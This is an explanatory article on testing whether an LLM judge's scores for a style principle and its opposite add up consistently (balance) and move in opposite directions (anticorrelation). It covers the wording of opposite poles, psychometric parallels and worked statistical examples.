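# Balance and anticorrelation: testing whether an LLM judge can score a principle and its opposite

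## LLM judges, principles and the origin of the two checks

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate a piece of text, called the response, which may come from a person or another model. Developers use judges for tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a cover letter. An ordinary program can't tell whether a cover letter is good, and paying people to read hundreds of thousands of them is slow and expensive.

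Many LLM judges rate quality in general, but a judge can also rate one narrow property, such as how persuasive a response is. Some applications also need a score for the opposite, how much the response avoids being persuasive. A response that scores high for persuasiveness should score low for avoiding persuasion. Balance and anticorrelation are two simple checks on whether this happens. They use only the judge's own scores and need no human ratings.

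### Scoring one response or comparing two

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early source on using LLMs as judges, includes prompts for two ways of judging. In one, the model explains its assessment of a single answer to a question, then rates it from 1 to 10. In the other, it compares two answers and picks the better one. Researchers usually call these absolute (or pointwise) scoring and pairwise comparison.

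The choice between comparing responses directly and scoring each one alone can affect how easily style sways a judge. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two responses each of four open-weight judges preferred. They then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the two responses directly, and in 9% when they scored each one alone.

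Absolute scores are steadier than direct comparisons, but they often fail to separate two responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses by both methods. Separate scores from 0 to 100 left 59.8% of the pairs tied, while direct comparison left 3.9% tied. Choosing by separate scores captured 21.1% of the possible gain over a random pick, compared with 61.2% for direct comparison. This is partly because judges score generously. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that overall ratings of single responses bunched near the top of a 1–10 scale and shifted from one run to the next.

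Balance and anticorrelation apply to absolute scores, since they need a number for each response under each question. This makes generous marking a direct problem for them, because a judge that gives high scores whatever the question will give high scores on two opposite questions.

### Principles and their poles

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of scoring criteria, distinguishes holistic judging, which gives one overall verdict, from analytic judging, which scores each dimension of quality separately. A principle here is one such dimension, a property that a response can have to a greater or lesser degree, such as "persuasive" or "casual".

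Every principle has two poles, following it and avoiding it. The judge scores the same response under two separate prompts, one for how far it follows the principle (the follow score, s+) and one for how far it avoids the principle (the avoid score, s−). For principles of style, neither pole is better, since some readers want a casual answer and others dislike it.

The avoiding pole is ambiguous because it can mean either the absence of a property or its opposite. A response that avoids being casual might be stiffly formal, or it might just contain no slang.

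### From scores to training labels

Judge scores are often used to compute training labels, the targets that another model learns to predict or prefer. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method. The judge decides whether a response meets each criterion on a weighted list. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets only the first and third earns 0.7.

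A training algorithm then samples several responses to the same query, eight in these experiments, and shifts the model toward those with higher rewards than the rest of the group. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, which is one reason to ask the judge for a rating instead of a yes or no. When Zhang and colleagues switched from true/false verdicts to ratings from 0 to 10, the share of tied responses fell in all eight of their settings, and the trained models scored higher on average in 10 of 16 comparisons. The ratings were no more accurate overall than the verdicts.

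Developers also use scores to build training pairs of preferred and rejected responses and to select fine-tuning examples, as Chen and colleagues document. However the scores are used in training, the new model learns any error that the judge makes consistently.

### The Arbitrary Preference Mapping benchmark

The two checks come from work on personalization. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) wanted to measure whether an assistant can adapt its style to a user from past prompts alone, when the user never states a preference. An assistant could score well on such a test without learning anything about the user, either by writing well in general or by relying on a stereotype, such as that chatty people like chatty answers. To address this, they built the Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM) benchmark, which deliberately makes the link between users' traits and their preferences arbitrary.

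The benchmark starts with ten user attributes that describe how a person writes prompts, such as verbose, anxious, tech-savvy and enthusiastic. In the default setting, each simulated user has one active attribute, with the value +1 if the user shows the trait and −1 if the user shows its opposite. A language model rewrites ordinary prompts from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, in that user's style, and the rewritten prompts become the user's history.

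On the other side stand ten response principles:

- persuasive
- elaborate
- casual
- prescriptive
- gentle
- acknowledges uncertainty
- emotionally neutral
- assumes no prior knowledge
- collaborative
- presents multiple perspectives

Spohn and colleagues chose these principles from 112 candidates. They had a judge score 10,000 responses on each candidate and dropped the 24 on which nearly every response got about the same score. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the separate directions in which scores vary, to guide their choice of ten principles that overlap as little as possible.

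The matrix C converts a user's attribute vector a into a preference vector p = Ca, with one entry per principle. An entry is positive if the user wants responses that follow the principle and negative if the user wants responses that avoid it. The reward for a response is the sum, over all principles, of the user's preference times the judge's score.

Suppose C links "enthusiastic" to "persuasive" with a plus sign. An enthusiastic user then wants persuasive answers, and a user with the opposite, dry manner wants answers that avoid persuasion. In the next run, the sign may flip, or "enthusiastic" may be linked to "casual" instead. The assistant never sees C, and the default experiments average over ten random draws of it. Stereotypes therefore don't help the assistant, and Spohn and colleagues prove that an assistant that ignores its user earns an expected reward of zero.

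The judge has to score both a principle and its opposite correctly, which is an unusual requirement. Any principle is as likely to be disliked as liked, so a score for "persuasive" counts in favour of a response for one user and against it for another.

### The trouble with one overall rating

Spohn and colleagues ran an experiment to show why they avoided the simpler design of asking the judge directly how well a response suits the user. They generated four responses to each of 100 UltraChat prompts. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, wrote three: one with no special instruction, one when told to write as if it knew the user well, and one when told to be warm. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a far smaller model in the same family, wrote the fourth with no special instruction. Neither model received any information about a user.

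The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It rated each response from 1 to 10 for overall quality and, in three versions, for personalization: with no description of the user, with a randomly drawn profile of attributes, and with a written persona. It also scored each response on the ten principles. For every prompt and principle, Spohn and colleagues then chose with equal probability whether to keep the score or replace it with 11 minus the score, and averaged the results. This sign-balanced principle score imitates the benchmark's random preferences.

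| Instruction (model) | Quality | Personalization, no user described | Personalization, attribute profile | Personalization, persona | Sign-balanced principle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3.5-27B) | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 | 5.52 |
| Write as if it knew the user (Qwen3.5-27B) | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 | 5.42 |
| Be warm (Qwen3.5-27B) | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 | 5.48 |
| None (Qwen3.5-0.8B) | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 | 5.40 |

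The jump from 1.90 to 8.89 is the striking figure, though it is also the easiest to excuse. With no user to check against, the judge could only rate whether a response looked personal. The persona column is the fairer test. There the pretence still more than doubled the score, from 0.81 to 1.78, for responses whose author knew nothing about the persona. (Averages below 1 should be impossible on a scale that starts at 1, so some recorded scores must have fallen outside it. The direction of that column deserves more trust than its exact values.)

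The ratings show two biases. One favors higher-quality responses. The small model's responses scored 16% to 30% lower than the large model's on all three personalization ratings, although neither model had anything to personalize with. The other favors responses that seem to know the user. Quality cannot explain this second bias, because the instruction to pretend to know the user lowered the quality rating from 8.06 to 6.46.

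Comparisons with human ratings also show that some LLM judges favour visible personalization. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked people to compare personalized responses with generic ones. People found 54.6% of the personalized responses no better, and all five LLM judges in the study gave higher ratings than the people did. Several open-weight judges favoured responses that openly mentioned a fact about the user, which made almost no difference to the human raters, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked such responses down.

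Every score in the last column is within about 2% of the midpoint of 5.5 because the coin toss guarantees it. A judge that answers 10 to everything would still average 5.5, since half of its scores stay at 10 and the other half become 1. Narrow questions may help reduce the bias, but this column can't show whether they do.

Other evidence suggests that narrow questions don't fully solve the problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited 12 LLM essay judges and found that scores for separate traits still had an average correlation of 0.26 after a statistical model had accounted for the expected scores. Judges can also mistake a fault for its opposite. In *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) gave five judges responses that failed to use relevant information about the user. In 26.6% of these cases, the judges reported that the response had used information it should have left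 alone.

### The two checks

Replacing a score with 11 minus the score rests on an assumption. It treats a judge that gives a response 8 for being persuasive as one that would give it 3 for avoiding persuasion. Spohn and colleagues put this to the test when they chose a judge for their benchmark, since existing tests of judges mostly concern helpfulness and safety and say little about style. They had each candidate score the same set of responses on every principle twice, once for each pole, and looked at two things:

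- **Balance:** for each response, the follow score and the avoid score should add up to about 11.
- **Anticorrelation:** across many responses, the avoid score should fall as the follow score rises.

The constant is 11 because the scale runs from 1 to 10, so that 10 mirrors 1, 9 mirrors 2, and so on.

A response to someone wondering whether to cycle to work might read, "Sell the car. You'll save a fortune and arrive wide awake." A judge that gives it 8 for being persuasive and 3 for avoiding persuasion is in perfect balance, with a sum of 11. A judge that gives it 8 and 7 has a sum of 15, and has in effect rated the same response as both strongly persuasive and largely free of persuasion.

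Checking for anticorrelation requires more than one response. Suppose a second response lists the yearly costs of a bicycle and a car. The first judge gives it 3 and 8, the reverse of its scores for the sales pitch. The second judge gives it 3 and 7. Those scores sum to 10, which is close to balance, but the avoid score is the same as it was for the sales pitch.

Questionnaire designers faced this problem long before language models existed. Some people agree with almost any statement, and if all the items in a questionnaire point the same way, that habit can't be distinguished from a strong trait. The old remedy, which Elek, Cígler and colleagues (2025) review in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*, is to word half of the items toward the opposite pole, so that someone with the trait has to agree with some items and disagree with others. Balancing the items does not remove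 the habit entirely, but *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a study of a short personality questionnaire, reports that it provides a rough measure of how much people agree regardless of content.

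## Asking about the opposite pole

Both checks compare a judge's answers to two questions. If the second question isn't worded to ask about the opposite end of the same property, a judge can answer both correctly and still fail.

### Three ways to word the question

The simplest wording negates the principle, like the "avoids" that Spohn and colleagues used. A negation works for any principle, including "assumes no prior knowledge", which has no obvious antonym. But the two prompts then differ by only a word or two, which some judges overlook. "Avoid" also means slightly more than "not". A clumsy sales pitch isn't persuasive, but it doesn't avoid persuasion either, because it is trying to persuade. A careful judge could fairly give it a low score on both questions.

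Naming an antonym removes the negation from the prompt, so the judge scores how terse a response is instead of how far it avoids being elaborate. But few antonyms are exact opposites. "Terse" suggests abruptness as well as brevity, so a short, friendly answer may deserve a low score for both "elaborate" and "terse".

The prompt can also describe the opposite behaviour in a sentence. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) used such descriptions to train models to follow written principles. A language model defined each principle and wrote an "antithesis" of it. For summaries, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, defined "concise" as brief and to the point and wrote, as the antithesis, that summaries should be "lengthy and include unnecessary details". The antithesis from Anthropic's Claude Opus added "meandering" and "convoluted".

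These opposites describe writing that is bad, not just long. A long summary in which every detail matters isn't concise, but it doesn't fit the description of "not concise" either. The same work turns "eloquent" into "simplistic, dull" and "motivational" into "discouraging and uninspiring", though some of its opposites are cleaner, such as "use only text" for a summary full of emojis. Fränken and colleagues needed contrasting instructions for training, where an exaggerated opposite may do little harm, but in a judge's prompt it changes the property that the judge measures.

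Describing the opposite pole in negative terms can make a bad judge look good. Suppose a judge ignores length and scores only the quality of the writing. It gives a good summary 9 for being concise and 2 for being "lengthy, meandering and convoluted", and it gives a poor summary 2 and 9. The judge passes both the balance and anticorrelation checks without measuring concision.

### Contradictories and contraries

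"She is sitting" and "She is not sitting" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true. "He is happy" and "He is sad" are contraries, so they can't both be true but can both be false. The examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006), which also points out that negation in everyday language doesn't always produce a contradictory.

The distinction between contradictories and contraries also applies to graded scores. If the two questions are contradictories, a response avoids the principle to exactly the degree that it fails to follow it, so the scores should add up to 11. If they are contraries, a response can't be strongly both but can be neither, so the sum can be anywhere from 2 to 11. A constant sum makes sense only if both questions measure the same thing on scales that run in opposite directions.

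The response "The library opens at nine on weekdays" is neither enthusiastic nor hostile, so a good judge gives it 1 for enthusiasm and 1 for hostility. These correct scores sum to 2, which is as far from 11 as possible.

The pair fails the anticorrelation check too. In research on mood, Feldman Barrett and Russell (1998), in *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect*, describe feelings by two components: how pleasant they are (x) and how activated, or energetic, they are (y). Enthusiasm is pleasant and energetic, so it is roughly x + y. Hostility is unpleasant and energetic, or −x + y. The covariance of the two is

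Cov(x + y, −x + y) = Var(y) − Var(x),

which is zero when x and y have the same variance. The difference in pleasantness pushes the scores apart, the shared energy pulls them together, and the two effects cancel out. A real opposite of "enthusiastic" has to reverse both components, as "listless" does.

Language models also treat rejecting one claim as different from accepting its opposite. In *BiasLab* (2026), Guey, Zhang and colleagues gave ten models pairs of mirrored claims, such as that remote work is better than office work and the reverse. The models rejected the disfavoured claim more strongly than they endorsed the other. This needn't be an error, because the claims are contraries and would both be false if the two ways of working were equally good. A model with a mild preference can therefore firmly reject one claim while only mildly accepting the other.

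### What "avoid" leaves open

"Avoid" can mean either the absence of a principle or its opposite. This ambiguity is convenient for the APM benchmark, since not every principle has a natural opposite, but it is a problem for the balance check.

The sentence about the library is neither "gentle" nor its opposite, "harsh". The table shows the correct scores under four combinations of readings. Each reading uses a scale from 1 to 10, with a midpoint of 5.5 that a judge limited to whole numbers would have to round.

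| Follow scale (1 to 10) | Avoid scale (1 to 10) | Follow score | Avoid score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh to gentle | Gentle to harsh | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Not gentle to gentle | Gentle to not gentle | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Not gentle to gentle | Not harsh to harsh | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harsh to gentle | Gentle to not gentle | 5.5 | 10 | 15.5 |

The sum for the same sentence ranges from 2 to 15.5, although the judge hasn't made a mistake in any row. An extremely gentle or extremely harsh response would sum to 11 in all four rows. The ambiguity therefore distorts the sum for responses near the middle, which may well include a large share of ordinary answers for a principle such as gentleness.

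The last row can't occur if the prompt asks how harsh the response is, because "harsh" doesn't mean "not gentle". When the prompt names the antonym, ambiguity about the scale can only make the sum less than 11. A sum well above 11 means the judge has scored the response too generously or the two properties can occur together.

The benchmark's judge, gpt-oss-120b, also rewrote the users' prompts, and its rewrites hint at how a model interprets the avoiding pole. Spohn and colleagues looked for the word pairs that set the two versions of each trait apart from the rest of the data. Prompts on the "avoid" side of "highly constrained" became chatty, with openings such as "hey could", while typical phrases on the "avoid" side of "enthusiastic" were "provide straightforward" and "provide factual". Spohn and colleagues note that these are styles of their own, not just neutral prose.

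For "anxious", by contrast, "nervous about" was more than 6,000 times as common in anxious prompts as in the comparison data, while the most distinctive phrase in the comparison data, "clear step", was only about six times as common there. The model seems to have written something close to the opposite of some traits, but for others text that mostly just lacked the trait. If a judge reads "avoid" in the same inconsistent way, the expected sum will differ from one principle to another.

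### Antonym scores that almost add up

The candidate principles for the benchmark include some antonyms, and Spohn and colleagues published the mean and standard deviation of each one's scores. The last column below gives the product of the two properties' loadings, which are their correlations with the principal component they share. This product is the part of the correlation between their scores that comes from that component; other components can add to it or offset it.

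| Pair | Means | Sum of means | Standard deviations | Product of loadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally neutral / appeals to emotion | 7.10 and 3.40 | 10.50 | 2.67 and 2.35 | −0.73 |
| Elaborate / terse | 6.32 and 3.63 | 9.95 | 1.83 and 2.18 | −0.50 |
| Acknowledges uncertainty / confident | 2.22 and 7.99 | 10.21 | 2.37 and 1.76 | −0.57 |
| Presents multiple perspectives / commits to one answer | 3.31 and 7.70 | 11.01 | 2.18 and 3.00 | −0.26 |

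The sums of the means are weak evidence of balance, even when they are close to 11. If a judge gives one response 10 on both the principle and its opposite, and another response 1 on both, each mean is 5.5. The means then add up to exactly 11, although the individual sums are 20 and 2 and the two scores rise and fall together.

The two scores can't add up to the same number every time. If they always added up to 11, they would have the same standard deviation, because each would be 11 minus the other. But the standard deviations are 2.18 for multiple perspectives and 3.00 for committing to one answer. Even with a perfect negative correlation, the sums would have a standard deviation of 3.00 − 2.18 = 0.82. If the scores were uncorrelated, it would be about 3.7, with the same means.

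This pair comes closest to 11 on average and has the weakest opposition on its shared component. This makes sense because an answer that lays out three views and then commits to one deserves a high score on both.

The sum also depends on the kind of text being scored. Spohn and colleagues also had 10,000 user prompts scored on a separate list of traits. The means for "verbose" and "terse" add up to 10.11 for responses but only 8.93 for prompts, presumably because many prompts are neither. The choice of antonym makes an even larger difference. "Unpolished" averages 2.34 for prompts. Pairing it with "articulate" gives a sum of 10.58, while pairing it with "meticulously edited" gives 7.96, probably because plenty of prompts are tidy without showing signs of careful editing.

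### The dispute over happy and sad

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether opposite feelings belong on a single scale. Early researchers expected happiness and sadness to be its two ends, but found that people's ratings of one barely predicted their ratings of the other. Many concluded that positive and negative feelings are independent.

One argument for measuring the positive and negative parts of an attitude separately is that a score near the middle of a single scale can mean either ambivalence or indifference. Priester and Petty (1996), who cite Kaplan (1972) among the researchers who wanted to separate the two parts for this reason, use the example of Hamlet, who both longs for death and fears it. On a scale from negative to positive, he might score near neutral, as would someone who doesn't care either way. Texts raise the same difficulty, since a review that praises a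 restaurant's food and savages its service could get the same score as a neutral list of its opening hours.

Green, Goldman and Salovey (1993) instead attributed the weak negative correlation between happiness and sadness to measurement error. Random errors weaken any correlation, and people who tend to agree with everything rate both feelings higher, which hides a negative correlation. Green and colleagues asked about the same feelings in several answer formats and used a statistical model to separate the feelings from the errors. Feldman Barrett and Russell report that this changed the correlation from −0.25 to −0.84. In their own first study, which used carefully matched opposites, they estimated a correlation of −0.92 between pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

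Tellegen, Watson and Clark (1999), in *On the Dimensional and Hierarchical Structure of Affect*, accepted that happiness and sadness largely form one dimension. But they maintained that energetic positive and negative feelings are relatively independent, as "enthusiastic" and "hostile" are.

A third explanation, the answer format, matters most for judges. Russell and Carroll (1999), in *On the bipolarity of positive and negative affect*, argued that the correlation to expect between opposites depends partly on this format. *The Phoenix of Bipolarity* (1999), their reply to critics, contrasts bipolar scales, which run from one opposite to the other (such as sad to happy), with unipolar scales, which run from neutral to one feeling. Without measurement error, true opposites correlate at −1 on bipolar scales but only −0.467 on unipolar ones.

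The lower figure follows from a short calculation. Suppose mood varies along one line, with a standard normal distribution centred on neutral. The happiness score is a person's distance above neutral, and zero for anyone below it. The sadness score is the reverse. Plotted against each other, the scores form an L, because nobody has both. Each score has a mean of 1/√(2π) and a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π). Since one of the two is always zero, their product is zero and their covariance is −1/(2π). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

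r = −1/(π − 1) ≈ −0.467.

A flawless judge that scores two antonyms on scales that start at zero could therefore have a pole correlation of about −0.47. The correlation also depends on the sample. If the average text lies one standard deviation toward one pole, the same calculation gives about −0.40.

Yik (2007), in *Culture, gender and the bipolarity of momentary affect*, therefore treats any correlation from −0.47 to −1 as consistent with true opposites. Tellegen, Watson and Clark had earlier proposed a much stricter rule, under which anything weaker than −0.71 indicated independence. A correlation of −0.6 would fit true opposites under Yik's rule but indicate independence under the earlier one. Yik's range is the better guide when the format is unipolar, but a correlation within it is weak evidence of true opposites, since imperfect opposites can produce one too.

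People don't always read a scale as its designer intended. *The Phoenix of Bipolarity* gives the example of a scale labelled "excitement", whose low end could mean calm, depressed or not excited. In *How Do Respondents Construe Ambiguous Response Formats of Affect Items?* (2003), when people rated how relaxed or tense they felt, they treated each scale as running from one opposite to the other. Watson and Tellegen found that the same format could work as a bipolar scale for "happy" and a unipolar scale for "sad". A judge may be just as inconsistent if its prompt doesn't explain what a score of 1 means.

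Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001), in *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, compared the one-line view with a model in which the two feelings can occur together. Rafaeli and Revelle (2006), in *A premature consensus*, used mood ratings from about 3,900 students to find which words were most opposed to "happy". "Sad" correlated with it at only −0.23, and 15 other items had stronger negative correlations. After a correction for differences in how lopsided the ratings were, 13 items were still more opposed to "happy" than "sad" was, which suggests that even an obvious pair of antonyms needs testing.

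### Telling a bad pair from a bad judge

The quickest way to test a pair is to look for a text that deserves two low scores or two high ones. The library sentence rules out "enthusiastic" and "hostile" as a pair. If no such text comes to mind, the pair may still be flawed, and human ratings can help check it.

People should score the same responses as the judge, with the same wording and scale. The two questions are best given to separate groups, because someone who has just scored a response 8 for gentleness may score it 3 for harshness to be consistent. Each response also needs several raters per question so that random errors largely average out.

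If human scores for a principle and its opposite add up to about the same number for every response and the judge's don't, the judge is at fault. If the human sums also vary from response to response, the questions need rewriting before the judge can be blamed. The judge is also suspect if its two scores move in opposite directions when people's don't, since it may be treating two separate properties as one.

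Rewriting often means labelling both ends of the scale. One prompt can define 1 as harsh and 10 as gentle, and the other can define 1 as gentle and 10 as harsh. Russell and Carroll recommend bipolar scales for routine use but not for studies of whether two feelings are opposites, because the labels make respondents treat them as opposites. Similarly, labelling both ends tests the judge more fairly once the two principles have been shown to be opposites, but it can hide the fact that they aren't. On a scale from hostile to enthusiastic, the library's opening hours and a letter that swings between rage and delight could both score 5.5 under either prompt, which would count as perfect balance.

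## Computing the balance error and the pole correlation

Given two prompts that cover opposite ends of the same property, the balance error measures balance and the pole correlation measures anticorrelation. A judge can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

### Balance error

To compute the balance error for one principle:

1. Add each response's follow score to its avoid score.
2. Subtract the lowest mark on the scale plus the highest, which is 11 on a scale from 1 to 10.
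3. Drop any minus signs and average the results over all the responses.

As a formula, with n responses,

Balance error = (1/n) Σ |s+ + s− − (min + max)|.

Since s+ + s− − 11 equals s+ − (11 − s−), the balance error is also the average gap between the follow score and the reversed avoid score, 11 − s−. The judge that gave the cycling sales pitch a follow score of 8 and an avoid score of 7 in effect rated its persuasiveness twice, as 8 and as 4.

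A perfect judge has a balance error of 0. The worst possible error on a 1–10 scale is 9, which requires every pair of scores to sum to 2 or 20. Three examples of failing judges help to interpret the values in between.

- **Random scores.** Suppose a judge picks both scores at random, with every mark equally likely. Of the 100 possible pairs, 10 add up to 11, 18 miss it by 1, 16 miss it by 2, and so on down to the 2 pairs that miss it by 9. The average miss is (18×1 + 16×2 + 14×3 + 12×4 + 10×5 + 8×6 + 6×7 + 4×8 + 2×9) / 100 = 3.3.
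- **A direction-blind judge.** This judge gives the same score s whichever pole the prompt names, so the sum is 2s. As s goes from 1 to 10, the sum misses 11 by 9, 7, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. If the judge uses every mark equally often, the balance error is 5.0.
- **A judge that always answers 8.** Every sum is 16, so the balance error is 5.

An error near 3.3 is therefore no better than random scoring, and a judge can easily do worse than that. But these values depend on the scale:

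| Judge | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 1.6 | 3.3 | 33.7 |
| Direction-blind, all marks equally common | 2.4 | 5.0 | 50.5 |
| Always the top mark | 4 | 9 | 100 |
| Always a middle mark (3, 5 or 50) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A balance error of 1.6 is what a random judge gets on a 1–5 scale, but only about half of what one gets on a 1–10 scale. Dividing by the width of the scale makes the errors roughly comparable, with random judges getting 0.40, 0.37 and 0.34.

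A judge may score differently when the scale changes, even after the scores are converted to a common range. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same responses on 13 scales and converted the results to a range of 0 to 100. For responses to Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the converted average was 97.4 on a scale from 0 to 5, 93.3 on a scale from 0 to 10 and 88.3 on an unusual scale from 0.3 to 0.7. Balance errors are therefore safest to compare when every judge has used the same scale.

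The last row of the table is the most worrying because a judge that always picks a middle mark gets a nearly perfect balance error even though it doesn't distinguish between any two responses.

Some real judges strongly favor one score. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked small open-weight models to rate the coherence of news summaries from 2 to 6. Two Llama models mostly answered 4, while two Qwen models leaned toward 2. On this scale, the scores for a principle and its opposite should add up to 8. A judge that always answered 4 would have a balance error of 0, and one that always answered 2 would have the worst possible error, 4, even though neither judge's scores would depend on the summaries.

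### The signed mean

The signed mean is the average of the same differences with their minus signs kept. It equals the average follow score plus the average avoid score, minus 11. A positive value means the judge's scores are too high across the two questions, and a negative value means they are too low.

Like the antonym averages, the signed mean can't replace the balance error, because sums that are too high cancel sums that are too low. But it helps explain a large balance error. If the balance error is 4 and the signed mean is +4, every sum is at least 11, and the judge is consistently generous. If the signed mean is 0 instead, some sums are far too high and others far too low.

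Sums that are all too high by the same amount are easier to correct than sums that err in both directions. If every sum is 15, subtracting 4 from each corrects them all, although we can't tell from the sums alone how to split the 4 between the two scores. If some sums are too high and others too low, no single subtraction corrects them all.

### Pole correlation

The pole correlation is Pearson's r between the follow scores and the avoid scores across responses. For one principle, with m+ and m− as the average follow and avoid scores,

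r = Σ (s+ − m+)(s− − m−) / √[Σ (s+ − m+)² × Σ (s− − m−)²].

Each term in the numerator is negative when a response is above average on one question and below average on the other. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and +1. An r of −1 means the pairs of scores lie exactly on a falling straight line, and +1 means they lie exactly on a rising one.

Because the formula uses only distances from the average, adding 3 to every avoid score leaves r unchanged. Multiplying every avoid score by the same positive number also leaves r unchanged. If a judge's follow scores are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and its avoid scores are 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, r is −1 even though the avoid scores change by only half as much. The paired scores sum to 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, which gives a balance error of 1.4.

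If either set of scores never varies, the formula divides zero by zero and r is undefined. This happens with the judge that always answers 8. Software usually returns a blank or an error code, and anyone who averages over the remaining principles will silently leave out the ones the judge scored worst on.

Spohn and colleagues read a correlation near −1 as a sign that the judge reliably distinguishes the poles, and one near 0 as a sign that it conflates them. But a judge that completely conflates the poles gives the same score to both questions, so its correlation is +1. A value near 0 can come from a judge that is only partly confused, from random scoring, or from responses that barely differ.

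### Four judges and five responses

The table shows how four invented judges might score the same five responses for one principle. The last column, explained below, gives the balance error after mixing up the pairs.

| Judge | Follow scores | Avoid scores | Balance error | Signed mean | Pole correlation | Balance error, pairs mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 9, 7, 6, 4, 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2.72 |
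| B | 7, 8, 8, 9, 10 | 8, 7, 7, 6, 5 | 4 | +4 | −1 | 4.00 |
| C | 5, 5, 6, 6, 5 | 6, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.48 |
| D | 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 4.2 | −0.2 | +1 | 2.76 |

Judge A passes both checks, and judge D, which is direction-blind, fails both. The other two show why one check isn't enough.

Judge B has a perfect pole correlation, because its avoid score drops by a point whenever its follow score rises by one. But each pair of scores adds up to 15. For example, it gives the first response 7 for following the principle and 8 for avoiding it. Its balance error is therefore worse than that of random scores.

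Judge C has the opposite problem. Its sums are nearly perfect at 11, 10, 11, 12 and 11, but the two scores show only a weak tendency to move in opposite directions. Its follow scores average 5.4 and its avoid scores 5.6. Multiplying each response's two distances from those averages gives −0.16, +0.24, −0.36, +0.24 and −0.16, which add up to −0.20. The squared distances add up to 1.2 for each question, so r = −0.20 / 1.2 = −0.17.

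Judges B and D have almost the same balance error for different reasons, and the signed mean distinguishes them. B's sums are too high by the same amount every time, while D's sums range from 4 to 18 and its errors nearly cancel when averaged.

Medical statisticians have long known about cases like judge B, since they often have to decide whether two instruments or two doctors agree. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman called it misleading to use correlation for this purpose. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns that two raters' scores can correlate perfectly when their agreement is low. The balance error measures agreement between the follow score and the reversed avoid score, so a strong pole correlation can't replace it.

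The last column of the table gives a random value for each judge, computed from that judge's own scores. It is the average miss over all 25 pairings of a follow score with an avoid score, including pairings across different responses. This preserves the judge's general tendencies, such as giving high or middle scores, but removes any link between the two scores of a response.

Judge A's error rises from 0 to 2.72 when the pairs are mixed, so its balance depends on pairing each follow score with the right avoid score. Judge C's error barely changes, from 0.4 to 0.48, because its good balance comes almost entirely from staying near the middle of the scale. Judge B's error doesn't change, because even its lowest follow score and lowest avoid score add up to more than 11. Judge D's error falls when the pairs are mixed, because its two scores move in the same direction instead of opposite directions.

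### Responses that hardly differ

The table can't show whether C is a poor judge. If all five responses were neutral, C's scores of 5 and 6 would be correct, and its weak correlation would reflect only small random errors. Judges A and D gave the same responses widely varying scores, but in practice there is no judge A to compare with.

The next table shows how much this can matter. One judge scores two sets of five responses and makes the same mistakes on both. In each set, its follow scores are 1 too high for the second response and 1 too low for the fourth, and its avoid scores are 1 too high for the first response and 1 too low for the fifth.

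| Set of responses | Correct follow scores | Judge's follow scores | Judge's avoid scores | Balance error | Pole correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 2, 5, 5, 6, 9 | 10, 7, 6, 4, 1 | 0.8 | −0.98 |
| All alike | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8, 9, 8, 7, 8 | 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The balance error is the same for both sets, but the pole correlation goes from −0.98 to 0. When responses don't differ on the principle, the correlation reflects only the judge's scoring mistakes.

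The same thing happens with physical instruments. *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* compared a new sensor's blood oxygen readings with those of a standard device. After exercise, the standard device's readings for the healthy young volunteers lay between 96% and 99%, a spread about as small as the device could resolve. A spread that narrow pushes the correlation toward zero however closely the two devices agree. Changing one of the 20 readings by a few points also shifted the correlation noticeably.

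A weak pole correlation with a small balance error can therefore mean either that the judge can't distinguish the responses or that the responses barely differ. The scores have the same narrow spread in both cases. Adding responses that clearly differ, such as a hard sell and a neutral list of facts, separates the two. If the scores still don't spread out, the judge can't distinguish the responses.

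The spread of follow scores varies considerably between principles in the APM benchmark. In the data that Spohn and colleagues published, the standard deviation is 3.19 for "prescriptive", about twice the 1.60 for "gentle". If the judge makes random errors of the same size on both, its pole correlation will be weaker for "gentle", even if it understands the two principles equally well.

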